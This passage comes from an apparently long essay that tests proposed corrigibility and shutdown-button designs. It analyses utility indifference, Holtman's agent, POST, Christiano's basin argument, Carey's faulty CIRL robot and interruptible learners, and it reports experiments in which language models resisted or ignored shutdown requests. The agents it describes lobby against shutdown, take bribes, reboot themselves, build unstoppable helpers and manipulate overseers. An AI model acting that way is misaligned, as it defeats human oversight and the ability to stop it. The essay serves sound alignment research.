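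The construction that Soares and colleagues analysed fails the third test outright. They say the version in Armstrong's 2015 paper avoids the failure in Theorem 6 but still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, for instance by taking bad gambles.

### Does Holtman's agent keep its corrigible layer?

Holtman set out to solve this problem and claims that the agent meets all five desiderata, including the one about successors. In one simulation, the car factory agent could change its own reward function without losing any production. It would raise the pre-press value of an electric car from 1 to 1.5, since it would have gone on building petrol cars anyway, but not to 2 (the value of a petrol car) or higher. It also would not raise the post-press value of a petrol car to 1 or more, which would have given it a reason to keep building petrol cars after the press. The agent therefore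 protects what its reward function makes it do, both before and after the press, but will change details that don't affect what it does.

A large enough bribe can overcome this protection. Holtman adds a Bribal Cat, which offers the agent petrol cars if it removes the reward term that makes it indifferent to the button. The agent turned down four cars but accepted six, then lobbied to delay the button press, as an agent without the term does. Because it could foresee the offer, in some runs it began lobbying before the Cat arrived, to put its successor in a better position. When Holtman subtracted 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent turned down 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. A petrol car is worth 2, so the penalty increased the bribe needed by 5,000 cars, as expected.

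Getting the agent to build helpers that can be stopped is more difficult. Holtman let the agent build a second petrol line, run by one of two equally costly helpers: one that stopped on command or one that never stopped. With the payment alone, the agent was indifferent between them, as Theorem 6 would suggest. It reliably chose the stoppable helper when Holtman added a penalty for situations in which an agent with the new rewards would do badly. An unstoppable petrol line triggers that penalty because each petrol car is worth −2 after the press. Cutting the payment to 90% also made the agent choose the stoppable helper, since it then cared a little about what would happen after a press, but the cut also brought back some of the lobbying.

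Neither method works for a helper that makes only petrol engines. After the button is pressed, the agent is rewarded for finished cars, so an endless supply of engines doesn't lower its reward, and it has no reason to make sure that the engine line can stop. Holtman answers that an advanced agent will usually be unsure what it will want from its helpers later, and so will prefer helpers that it can stop and redirect. That is plausible, but it gives the agent control over the helpers. People need the helpers to stop when they press the button, and an agent that is indifferent to extra engines may never send the signal to stop.

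Holtman acknowledges that the claim about successors relies on this expected preference. The proofs also assume that at least one of the agent's best actions always leaves its reward function intact. Holtman's agent therefore passes the third test if nothing in its world gives it enough incentive to change its reward function, and if it will want control over its helpers for other reasons and use that control after a button press.

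### Would a POST agent fill in its gaps?

A POST agent might foresee money pumps and protect itself by ranking short histories against long ones. Thornley thinks it would have no reason to, since it can avoid the pumps by sticking to a plan.

Running the test directly gives Thornley some further support. In the earlier example, the agent earned £10 or £20, depending on when the shutdown came, minus £1 if it blocked the button. If it rewrote itself to prefer longer histories, the new agent would block the button and earn £9 or £19. The present agent compares these results one length at a time, sees that it would lose £1 either way, and refuses the rewrite. For the same reason, it would refuse a rewrite that made it seek early shutdown, if seeking shutdown also cost something.

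The agent keeps its gaps because dropping them would cost it money, not because it values them. If a rewrite cost nothing at any length, the agent would have no preference and might choose the rewrite at random. It would accept a rewrite that brought in slightly more money at every length.

This weakness shows up when the agent can build helpers. Suppose it can build a program that keeps earning after the agent has shut down and brings in another £5. If the agent counts that money, building the program gives it £15 or £25 instead of £10 or £20. The agent is better off at both lengths, so POST gives it no reason not to build the program, and it gains nothing by making the program obey the button.

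Thornley accepts that helpers are a concern but expects the danger to be manageable in practice. The easiest helper for an AI to make is an exact copy of itself, which would have the same gaps. To make a capable helper without those gaps, the agent would probably have to train one, and would then face the problem of controlling what the new agent wants. People could also watch for such training more easily than for every possible kind of resistance. I find this convincing for helpers as capable as the agent, but less so for the software in Soares and colleagues' example. A program that runs a crane and ignores the shutdown button isn't a copy of the agent and isn't hard to write.

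### Is corrigibility a basin of attraction?

All these constructions try to preserve a feature exactly. Paul Christiano (2017), in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, thinks this makes the problem look harder than it is. He describes an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that it shut down when asked. The agent shuts down because the overseer wants it to, and needs neither new evidence nor "delicately balanced incentives".

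Suppose this agent has a slightly wrong idea of what its overseer wants. An ordinary agent would pass its mistaken preferences on to any successor it built, but Christiano's agent knows that the overseer would like the mistake corrected, so it tries to build a successor with a more accurate idea. He concludes that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that agents that start close enough to it tend to move closer. He compares successive AI systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps don't matter, rather than along a balance beam.

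A hypothetical example shows why this would be valuable. Suppose each new version of an AI adds one unit of error. The tenth version has ten units if each version keeps all the error it inherits, but the total never reaches two if each version first removes half of what it inherits.

This property is stronger than reflective stability, which only requires an agent to keep what it has. Christiano cautions that some changes that look small would still stop the agent from moving toward corrigibility, that designers have to make such changes unlikely, and that his argument is "not at all formal". The argument also doesn't apply to agents that accept correction only because they share our long-term values, since a slight difference in values can turn such an agent and its overseer into adversaries.

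Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, defends a different version. Harms doubts that training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences will make it corrigible, and proposes making corrigibility its only goal. Most goals give an agent a reason to protect them. Harms argues that corrigibility is almost the only useful goal that doesn't, so a nearly corrigible AI should help its makers correct its remaining faults. Harms noted in an interview with Robert Wiblin that essentially nobody has tested the idea in practice. Harms has since acknowledged that the image of a basin hides a difficulty, because a small change to a mind may make a large difference to how corrigible it is.

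Gillen (2025) gives the most detailed criticism in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. Gillen imagines designing a new kind of cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake. We would soon find and repair the leaks, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and no amount of further lake testing would show whether it could. The storm corresponds to the AI's situation after it has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does.

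Gillen uses human psychology to suggest what might go wrong. Someone may have habits that please their parents and teachers, then examine those habits and find they don't endorse them. Someone else may behave well by imagining a mentor's approval, and later learn the mentor's blind spots. Neither could have reported the problem in advance. An AI that sincerely wants correction may likewise be guessing about its future self, just as its engineers are. The engineers can train away any bad behaviour they notice, but they may only be teaching the AI to pass their tests. In the example with numbers, the errors that nobody can detect keep adding up.

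One commenter asks why the AI couldn't go through a middle stage in which it begins to notice a problem and still wants to report it. Gillen grants that this is possible but expects most such changes to be quick, since people who realise they don't endorse a habit usually realise it all at once. The commenter replies that people often take years to change a habit, and that those who lose their religion tend to do so in stages. Gillen accepts the comparison with religion, likens the engineers to a pastor who tries to catch doubts early, and agrees that catching them early sometimes works. Another researcher, Seth Herd, had argued for something like the basin and now thinks there isn't much of one, although he remains more hopeful than Gillen that modest improvements to current methods could be enough.

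Christiano and Gillen could both be right about what a corrigible agent would do when it finds a fault in itself. They disagree about whether it will find the important faults while it still wants to fix them. Christiano's proposal passes the third test if we assume the agent will. Gillen's ship is a good reason not to take that assumption for granted, but I don't think it supports Gillen's estimate that the approach is "near guaranteed to fail". Gillen reached that estimate by imagining faults that could survive testing, and admits that looking for such faults may lead someone to overestimate the risk.

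### What stability is worth

Passing this test isn't sufficient, because stability preserves bad goals as well as good fixes. An agent that wants only paperclips passes easily, since it has reason to keep that goal. The naive combination also passes, though it may lock the door to the room with the button.

Keeping the fix can even count against a design. Holtman's agent has an incentive to block anything that would corrupt its reward function, and in Holtman's model people are part of the physical world. If the programmers found a mistake in the rewards that apply after a button press, the agent would have the same incentive to stop them from correcting it. Corrigibility includes letting programmers alter the system, so an agent that guards its shutdown behaviour too firmly isn't corrigible. Harms's proposal has an advantage here, if it works, because an agent whose only goal is to accept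 correction has no other goal to guard.

Whether stability is necessary depends on what the system can do. Holtman gives the example of a self-driving car with an emergency off switch that nothing under the car's control can damage. The car can't rewrite itself or build anything, so it makes no difference whether it would keep the switch if it could. A bolted-on routine is reasonable for such a machine.

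This group is smaller than it may seem. Holtman argues that any sufficiently advanced agent with an internet connection can create or take control of new equipment. An AI with no access to its own code may still write software for other machines, which is all the example about construction requires, or advise the engineers designing its successor. If a fix works only because the agent can't reach its own code, it passes this test on the assumption that the agent will never gain access, and somebody has to recheck that assumption whenever the system gets a new tool.

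## Fourth test: does the fix hold in situations its designers did not foresee?

Designers usually write a fix with particular failures in mind and take much else for granted. The agent may later find a way around the fix that nobody thought of, or one of the designers' assumptions may turn out to be false.

### Penalties and the next-best plan

Arbital's *Patch resistance* describes several attempts to repair a shutdown function. The programmers write the function, and the agent deletes it. They subtract a million points if the agent deletes or disables the function, so the agent lets it run but first writes another function that reboots the agent afterwards. They then subtract a million points if the agent continues to operate after a shutdown, so it builds a subagent that carries on its work while the agent is technically off.

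Suppose the agent expects to make 50 paperclips if it really stops, 99 if it deletes the function, 98 if it reboots and 97 if it leaves a subagent running. If deleting the function is penalized, the agent reboots instead, and if rebooting is penalized too, it leaves a subagent running. Each penalty lowers its expected output by only one paperclip, and people still can't stop the work. Raising the penalty to a billion wouldn't help, since the agent avoids every plan that incurs it. The penalties work only if they cover every plan the agent can find that would make more than 50 paperclips.

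The agent moves to the nearest unblocked strategy, which is the plan most like the forbidden one among those the prohibition doesn't cover. Arbital calls a problem patch-resistant if most simple fixes make it reappear somewhere else. A patch-resistant problem may still have a solution.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives three conditions under which we should expect an agent to replace a blocked plan with a similar one. First, the agent chooses plans for their results, so a similar plan may serve it equally well. Second, the possible plans are too varied for designers to be sure they have described all the similar ones. Third, the designers can't specify exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition, because a designer who forbids the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none plays the same role. A list of penalties may be enough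 for an agent that never leaves a domain that small.

In a richer domain, the list fails because each penalty covers a particular method, and the agent can use other methods to get the result its goal rewards. For example, a penalty for deleting a function doesn't make creating a subagent less attractive. A complete list can also become incomplete as the agent becomes more capable and considers more plans. Arbital predicts that anything programmers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will break at a much higher one.

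The naive combination of U_N and U_S does better here. Once the button is pressed, the agent's utility no longer depends on paperclips, so it has no reason to look for ways to make more. The combination can still fail if U_S is a poor definition of shutting down, or if the agent built a helper before then.

Arbital recommends listing the plans an agent may use instead of those it may not. If designers forget to permit a safe plan, the agent is less useful, but if they forget to forbid a dangerous one, the agent might carry it out.

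A commenter on the article agrees that maximising something while using an ad hoc penalty to exclude bad solutions looks "totally doomed", but doubts that reasonable people would build such a system. The commenter sees the problem as an argument against giving AI systems any explicit goals. The reply is that even a system designed to do what people approve of will probably, at some point, choose the best option from a wide range, and the problem will then return. The two sides disagree more about whether advanced systems will maximise anything than about what would happen if they did.

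### Breaking the assumptions one at a time

Nobody can list the situations that designers failed to foresee, but an evaluator can list what a construction takes for granted. The assumptions fall into three groups:

1. The agent. Do the goals it considers possible include the right one? Are its forecasts consistent? Can it represent being shut down, or edit the part of itself that handles shutdown?
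2. The human. When do people press the button, how often do they make mistakes, and can the agent mislead them?
3. The button. Does the signal always arrive? Can the agent avoid it, or somebody else forge it? Does it also stop the agent's helpers?

The evaluator then breaks each assumption, first slightly and then badly, while keeping the others, and works out what the agent would do. The construction may degrade, so that the agent works less well or needs more supervision, or it may reverse, so that the agent starts working against the button. Reversal is much worse, because people are especially likely to need the button when something has gone wrong.

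### A robot with a sign error

In the off-switch game, the robot doesn't know what the human wants, but the right answer is among the possibilities it considers. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, breaks this assumption. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework behind the off-switch game.)

Carey's robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which and can advise the robot. In 90% of cases the robot has the correct reward function. In the other 10%, a programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus, and the robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It doesn't know that its reward function might be wrong.

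A working robot takes the human's advice because it learns from the advice whether the risky action is worth 2 or −50. The faulty robot instead infers from the advice whether the action is worth 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human says. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and the action is harmful, which contributes −2.5 to the human's expected value. The human can't gain more than 2 in any other case, so the game has a negative expected value.

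Carey then adds a shutdown order, worth 0 to the human, and tries several ways of making the robot obey it. The last column of the table shows whether the human has any strategy with a positive expected value.

| Version of the game | What the faulty robot does | Can the human come out ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | No |
| Programmers hard-code obedience | Shuts down | Yes, by 0.9 on average |
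| Hard-coded, but the robot can avoid the button | Avoids it | No |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does the working robot | No, the average is 0 |
| Reward matches what the robot expects from carrying on, and avoiding the button costs a little | Shuts down | Yes |
| The same reward, but avoiding the button gains a little | Avoids it | No |

The 0.9 comes from recommending the safe action and then ordering a shutdown if the robot starts the risky one. A working robot takes the advice and produces 1, while a faulty one shuts down and produces 0. When the faulty robot can avoid the button, it does so because it thinks people occasionally give the wrong order, and it would consider any shutdown order to be such a mistake. The last two rows use a simple version of utility indifference, and the outcome depends on something as minor as whether the robot can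 find another use for the button's hardware.

The 10% error rate is only an illustration. At 1%, the expected loss would be 0.25, and the human would gain on average even without a button. But people need to stop the faulty robots, and a lower error rate doesn't make a faulty robot more obedient.

The robot can also greatly underestimate how bad an outcome is and still defer, but it stops deferring if it mistakes a bad outcome for a slightly good one. Shutting down is worth 0, so if the robot thought the harmful case was worth −1 instead of −50, it would still obey the order. If it thought the harmful case was worth +1, it would refuse.

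One could reply that a well-designed robot should also doubt its reward function. Carey answers that it would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers would have to use approximations, which could also contain errors.

A check on the robot may miss the same error that the robot makes. Carey considers a safeguard in which the robot follows human suggestions for a trial period and then acts for itself only if its model has predicted them accurately. Suppose the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. If the human chooses the good action every time, the robot predicts every choice correctly, passes the trial, and then takes the bad action forever. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

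Carey accepts that some part of any system has to work, but wants that part to be small. Carey proposes a module that watches for shutdown commands and overrides everything else, with code simple enough to verify. The robot should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if its reward function and initial beliefs are wrong. Without those incentives, the module is another ad hoc addition. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't supply one.

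The off-switch game therefore passes the fourth test only if the goals the robot considers possible include one close enough to the true goal for the robot to recognise harm.

### Learners that ignore interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), ask how to stop human interventions from changing what an agent learns about its task. Their example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing in boxes from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, someone has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it gets nothing. The interruptions give the robot a reason to stay indoors, although the outdoor work is more important.

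An agent is safely interruptible if, even after repeated interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Suppose an agent can earn 1 per step by entering an area where people sometimes override it, or 0.9 by staying away, and a reward loses half its value with each step of delay. Without interruptions, entering is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying away is worth 1.8. If people override the agent at least half the time, entering is worth at most 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account would then stay away, but a safely interruptible agent would still enter.

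By this definition Q-learning is safely interruptible, because it updates its estimates as if it will always take the best next action. SARSA isn't, but Orseau and Armstrong repair it by updating its estimates with the action it would have chosen if nobody had intervened.

The Q-learner ignores interruptions only because it has no way to represent them. Suppose instead that an agent has an accurate model of itself and of the people who override it. If it plans with that model, it can work out that entering the area is worth only 1.75. It then has a reason to stay away, or to disable the override and earn 2, so it no longer ignores interruptions.

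Orseau and Armstrong have a partial answer. They prove that designers could make even an ideal agent, one that learns to act optimally in every deterministic computable environment, safely interruptible in a somewhat weaker sense. Such an agent is far from ignorant about the world. However, they model an interruption as a change to the agent's own behaviour, not as an event in its environment, so this agent also plans as though it will carry out every action it chooses. We can't tell from the theorem whether an agent that could read its own code would keep planning that way.

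The other assumptions matter less. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has designed a correct reward function. If the reward is wrong, the agent still doesn't learn to avoid interruptions, but it learns nothing else from them either, so it will return to the harmful behaviour as soon as the interruption ends. This counts as degradation because people can interrupt it again. Their proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent can always get from any situation to any other, so it doesn't cover irreversible accidents.

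"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves scheduled interruptions as an open problem that may need a completely different solution. If people stop a robot every night at 2 a.m., it ought to finish or secure its work beforehand, but an agent that acts as though nobody will interrupt it has no reason to. Interruptible learners pass the fourth test if they never start to plan around interruptions and nobody needs them to.

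### Guarantees for new settings

Instead of finding failures one at a time, one could try to prove that an agent will behave well in settings nobody has examined. *Human Control* does this by defining three properties:

1. An agent is obedient if it and all its subagents would shut down whenever the human asked.
2. It ensures vigilance if the human always asks for a shutdown when, given what the human knows, carrying on has a lower expected utility than shutting down.
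3. It is cautious if shutting it down has an expected utility of at least 0 for the human, where 0 is a neutral outcome.

If the agent is obedient and cautious and the human is vigilant, the agent is shutdown instructable, and its expected utility for the human is never negative. When continuing would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant human asks for a shutdown and an obedient agent complies. The human therefore does at least as well as if the agent had always shut down. Caution ensures that always shutting down would have been acceptable. Without it, an agent could keep itself running by making itself indispensable.

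The formal definition of obedience is P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is the request and S = 0 is shutdown. The "do" means we imagine someone making the request in any circumstances, including those in which nobody actually would. This is more demanding than obeying every request people actually make. An agent that would ignore a shutdown request during a power cut isn't obedient by this definition, even if nobody ever makes a request then and the agent obeys all the requests it does receive.

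*Human Control* shows why the difference matters with the example of a chatbot that manipulates its user into saying the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they say. It shuts down exactly when that would be better for the user. If the user's values change so that they simply want the chatbot to do as it is told, it still does the opposite, which is worth −1 to the user, whereas shutting down would have been worth 0. *Human Control* proves that an agent that is obedient and ensures vigilance will leave the human at least as well off as shutting it down would, even if the human's values and behaviour change, so long as the changes don't make the human less vigilant.

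Utility indifference achieves only the weaker kind of obedience, and even that requires further assumptions. A variant called causal indifference can achieve the stronger kind. The agent plans for both a press and no press, while ignoring any effect its actions might have on which happens. This closely resembles the fixed weights that Arbital called a hack, yet under the variant's assumptions the agent prepares for a press and doesn't build helpers that disobey. Both variants assume that an agent with no reason to influence the human will leave the human vigilant, but an agent with no interest in deceiving people may still fail to tell them something they need to know.

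In these definitions, vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility function. If designers could write that function down, they could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. The definitions are therefore more useful for checking constructions than for building them.

In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) offer a narrower guarantee that doesn't require the human's utility function. They start with an agent known to shut down in one setting and ask whether it will also do so in a similar one. Shutting down here means reaching one of a set of safe states that the agent can't leave.

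Their first result covers agents that come close to maximising a known reward. Suppose every policy within some margin of the best one reaches a safe state in fewer than 10 steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar setting, every policy within half that margin reaches one in fewer than 11, unless it "plays dead". A policy plays dead if it goes to a state that closely resembles a safe one but that it can later leave. Arbital's agent, which shuts down and then reboots, is an example. An arbitrarily small change to the setting can create such a state, and an agent that used to shut down may then never do so.

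Gunter and colleagues' second result covers systems such as language models, whose behaviour changes only gradually as the numerical representation of their input changes. It puts an upper limit on how quickly the probability of not shutting down can rise as the setting moves away from the one engineers tested.

Both results give engineers something to measure, but an unforeseen situation may not resemble any they have tested. The first also requires them to know what reward the agent is pursuing, so it doesn't help if training has produced an unintended goal. The framework also allows an agent to resist for a while, or to talk people out of pressing the button, as long as it shuts down in the end.

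### What language models do when told to stop

In the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues described earlier, an instruction to comply almost eliminated resistance in two of the three most resistant models, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. Thorstad reports that a clearer instruction lowered this only to 67%, while a statement that shutdown had priority over everything else lowered it to 2%. He adds that resistance after instruction was largely limited to one of thirteen models, in a single task where no serious harm was possible.

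In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda describe the follow-up that removed the resistance to shutdown. With the original instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once in only 7% of 1,000 runs, though this strict measure counts trying to submit answers early as non-compliance. Telling the model in advance to allow a shutdown raised compliance to 84%. A stronger version of that instruction raised it to 100%, even when the model was told that a newer model would replace it. The same instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini. All three models also complied every time if the shutdown came after they had finished their task.

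Rajamanoharan and Nanda blame unclear priorities, though they don't rule out a mild preference for staying on. A commenter objects that the clearer instructions are themselves patches, because the model had still worked out that it couldn't finish the task if it was off, and nobody can write an instruction against every harmful thing that might help with a task. The reply is that these results are evidence only of staying on to finish a particular task, not of a general tendency toward self-preservation. Either way, a designer who relies on instructions would have to anticipate how a model will interpret them in untested situations, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that theirs would work everywhere.

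*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Thornley, reports a much larger experiment that covers more situations. The researchers inserted a shutdown request into the record of a task that an AI agent had partly completed, then observed how a model responded. They tested seven models on 150 programming tasks and sessions, with six different requests at ten points in each, for 63,000 tests in total. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine.

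Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of standard tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. Rates varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9% of tests on the first set and 11.7% on the second, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3% on any of the three. Some models confirmed that the request was genuine and carried on anyway, often to finish the task. Kimi K3 received one order to stop that mentioned a nearly exhausted budget, and decided to work faster instead.

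Without the signature check, non-compliance on the second set of tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23% for Fable 5. Biyani and colleagues also hid 32 forged shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had usually obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the forgeries. Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none.

None of these experiments tested a formal construction. The models had instructions and ordinary training, so whether they complied or resisted is not evidence for or against utility indifference or POST. The results are also a limited guide to how a model will behave. On the developers' sessions, four of the models complied in all of about 3,000 tests each. Even if those tests had been independent, that result would be consistent with a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, and they were not independent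 because they reused the same 50 sessions. The tests also gave the models no chance to prevent a request, so a model that would talk its operator out of making one would get a perfect score.

The experiments can show which assumptions real systems are likely to break. In the three-step model of Soares and colleagues, the agent can always tell whether the programmers have pressed the button. The forged requests show that this is a substantial assumption. An agent with a perfect compensation term would still need to know which messages count as a press, and a mistake would make it either ignore its programmers or obey a stranger. Holtman's signed permission messages address this problem directly, while most other constructions leave it to whoever builds the button.

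## Fifth test: how has the fix fared against new counterexamples?

Utility indifference has a long enough record to show how this test works. Arbital describes a series of versions and how each one breaks. The earliest uses the recalculated offset, which failed the third test because it leaves the agent either in conflict with its later selves or unconcerned about what happens after the shutdown button is pressed. The compensation term of Soares and colleagues has a further problem, which recurred in versions without compensation.

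### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is about to see a coin toss. Under U_N, heads is worth 10 and tails is worth nothing. The agent can either watch or build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Suppose people may also press the button, for reasons unrelated to the coin.

After a press, the compensation term gives the agent whatever it would have expected under U_N if the button had not been pressed. If the agent watches, it expects 5 without a press, so watching scores 5. If it builds the arm, the button can stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10 without a press. When the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button, the agent shuts down, and the compensation brings its total to 10. Building the arm therefore scores 10, although the arm does not affect the coin.

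This is managing the news, and because it works at any odds, it also distorts the agent's choice of gambles. Given a choice between a guaranteed 10 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of 20, the agent would take the gamble and arrange for a press whenever it lost, because every case without a press would then be worth 20. An agent that can't reach its own button could commit itself to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that people press the button. The agent also has a reason to change the programmers if they tend to shut it down when it gets something it values highly.

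### Fixed weights and the asteroid

The coin also defeats the fixed-weight rule, which has no compensation term. With a weight of 0.75 on U_N, watching contributes 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 to the agent's score and the arm contributes 7.5.

Arbital's own counterexample is an asteroid that has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. Suppose an impact is worth −100 under U_N, a miss is worth 0, and U_S does not depend on asteroids. If the agent leaves the button alone, the U_N part of its score is 0.75 × 0.99 × −100 = −74.25. If it takes control of the button and commits to pressing it exactly when the asteroid hits, an impact never occurs without a press, so the U_N part rises to 0 even though the asteroid is just as likely to hit. By the same reasoning, the agent could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as though it had a 75% chance of winning.

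The naive combination of U_N and U_S would fail differently here. An agent with that combination might try to make a press more likely, because the asteroid matters less under U_S. With fixed weights, a press is no more attractive than before, and the agent gains instead by choosing which events coincide with it.

### Why both fail

Both agents reason as if their choices couldn't change the chance of a press. The compensated agent acts as though that chance were always 0, and the other as though it were always 0.25.

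Building the arm raises the agent's expected U_N given no press from 5 to 10, but it also lowers the chance of no press, from 1 to 0.5 if nobody else touches the button. An agent that counted both effects would calculate an expected U_N of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and see that the arm gains it nothing. The compensated agent ignores the lower chance of no press. The agent with the asteroid likewise ignores that its commitment leaves only a 1% chance of no press.

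Simply making the agent count the fall would not work, because ignoring the chance of a press is what stops it from manipulating the button. A repair has to keep that indifference without letting the agent make a press depend on whether its luck is good or bad.

### Looking for a stable action

Under Olah and Taylor's rule, the agent looks for a stable action, which is one that is best if the chance of a button press is held fixed at some value and that also produces that chance. Arbital's discussion starts with a simplified form, in which the agent still calculates what to expect given that a press does or doesn't happen.

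Suppose an impact is worth −100 under U_S too, and the agent begins with a 10% chance of a press. Tying the button to an impact then scores −10, and leaving it alone scores −99. But tying it makes a press 99% likely, and at 99% it is better to press the button exactly when the asteroid misses, which scores −1. That makes a press 1% likely, and at 1% it is better to tie the button to an impact again, so no action is stable. If U_S ignores the asteroid, as it did before, there is a stable action, but it is the wrong one. Tying the button to an impact makes a press 99% likely, and it is still the best choice when the chance is fixed at 99%.

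The rule Olah and Taylor actually proposed differs in two ways. The agent may choose at random between actions, and *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* shows that a stable mixture then always exists. The agent also holds the button's state fixed when it compares actions, even if an action would change it. The post illustrates this with four actions.

| Action | Score if not pressed | Score if pressed | Leads to a press? |
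|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | 10 | No |
| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| Make 10 paperclips | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | 9 | 0 | No |

No single action is stable. If the agent shuts down at once, for example, nobody presses the button, so it would have done better to make paperclips. The stable mixture is to shut down half the time and make ten paperclips the other half. The chance of a press is then 0.5, both actions score 5, and destroying the button scores only 4.5.

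So the agent leaves the button intact, as intended. But it shuts down only when the button isn't pressed and makes paperclips only when it is, so its real score is always 0. The post also considers a ten-step version in which the agent can go on making paperclips after a press. Its author tried other decision rules to prevent this but couldn't find one that was reflectively stable.

### Counterfactuals as the cure

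Soares and colleagues compare their agent to one that follows evidential decision theory, which rates an action by what the agent should expect on learning that it has taken that action. David Lewis criticised the theory in 1981 for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". The usual remedy is causal decision theory, which rates an action only by what it causes. Soares and colleagues suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might also fix their agent, but they leave the details to future work.

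Olah and Taylor's rule uses Judea Pearl's do() operation. To evaluate do(no press), the agent imagines that something outside the situation has set the button to unpressed, whatever would normally have caused a press, and draws no conclusions about those causes. In the coin example, an agent with an arm that learned the button was unpressed could infer that the coin landed heads. Under do(no press) it can't infer this, so it still treats the coin as fair, and building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. In the asteroid example, the U_N part of the score at a weight of 0.75 is −74.25 whether or not the agent ties the button to an impact.

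This is a better repair than forbidding arms. It handles the coin, the asteroid and the lottery ticket together, because in each case the agent was treating a press as evidence about something a press doesn't affect. It also comes from a theory that people developed for other reasons.

Arbital nonetheless suspected that the agent might misbehave because it would give little or no probability to the actual world, where the state of the button depends on what people do. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* makes this precise by replacing the imagined intervention with a die roll. On one very rare result, an invisible mechanism stops the button from going down. On another, equally rare result, the mechanism presses the button. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent's utility counts only the two rare results, so nothing the agent does to the button can affect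 its utility.

The first problem is that the agent takes bad bets. It cares only about cases where the die decides the button's state, so it acts as though people's attempts to press the button made no difference. Suppose people try to press it half the time. The agent then acts as if there were a one-half chance that the button's final state won't match what people tried to do, so it would pay 40p for a bet that pays £1 on a mismatch, even though mismatches almost never happen.

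The second problem is more serious. Suppose people will attack the agent with bombs if they try to press the button and it is stuck. The button almost never sticks, but half of the agent's utility comes from the cases where it does. If the agent expects a utility of 10 without an attack and 0 with one, and people try to press the button 20% of the time, its expected utility in those cases is 8. If manipulating people so that they never attack lowers its utility by 1, doing so would raise that figure to 9. The agent can't see the die, so it manipulates people in the ordinary cases too. Telling people not to use bombs would remove this particular incentive, but according to the post, that solution is brittle and unrealistic.

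*Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* addresses a similar problem. An agent that is indifferent between people changing its goal and people trying but failing to change it has to plan for a very odd world, in which people keep trying, panic, or attempt to shut it down. It would be better for the agent to be indifferent between people choosing one goal and people choosing the other. But an earlier way of doing that allowed what the post calls "infinite improbability drives", so the post proposes a method meant to avoid both problems.

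### Reading a record like this one

The number of counterexamples says little by itself. A construction that many people have studied will collect more of them than one that nobody has read. It is more useful to ask three things about each counterexample and its repair:

1. Does the counterexample lie inside the construction's stated premises?
2. Does the repair remove the cause or only one instance?
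3. Does the repair predict anything beyond the case that prompted it?

The earlier coin example falls within the premises, since one of the five desiderata is that the agent has no reason to cause a press. An example from the comments on *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* is harder to classify. A fair coin decides whether someone will press the button. The agent sees the coin, then makes either a paperclip, which is worth 6 if there is a press, or a staple, which is worth 4 if there isn't. Following the coin would earn an average of 5, but the rule makes the agent treat the coin as unrelated to the button, so it always makes a paperclip and earns an average of 3. One commenter thinks the designers wanted this, because the coin matters only through the button. Another replies that a shutdown fix should do more: if people are reaching for the button, the agent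 should treat that as a warning and limit the damage, without trying to influence them. This counterexample adds a desideratum, so it shows that the rule is limited, not that it fails at its original task.

A critic may be unsure which kind of counterexample they have found. In a discussion of *Stop button towards a causal solution*, one commenter argues that an AI would gain by disconnecting the wires from its button, but then concedes that preventing this may have been outside the proposal's scope. The proposer should state the scope in advance, because otherwise any counterexample can later be dismissed as outside it.

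The evaluator can test whether a repair removes the cause of the failure by changing the details of the counterexample and running it again. If designers forbid the agent to build an arm, the agent can still provoke the programmers into pressing the button when the coin lands tails, so the ban doesn't remove the cause. With do(), neither building the arm nor provoking the programmers helps the agent.

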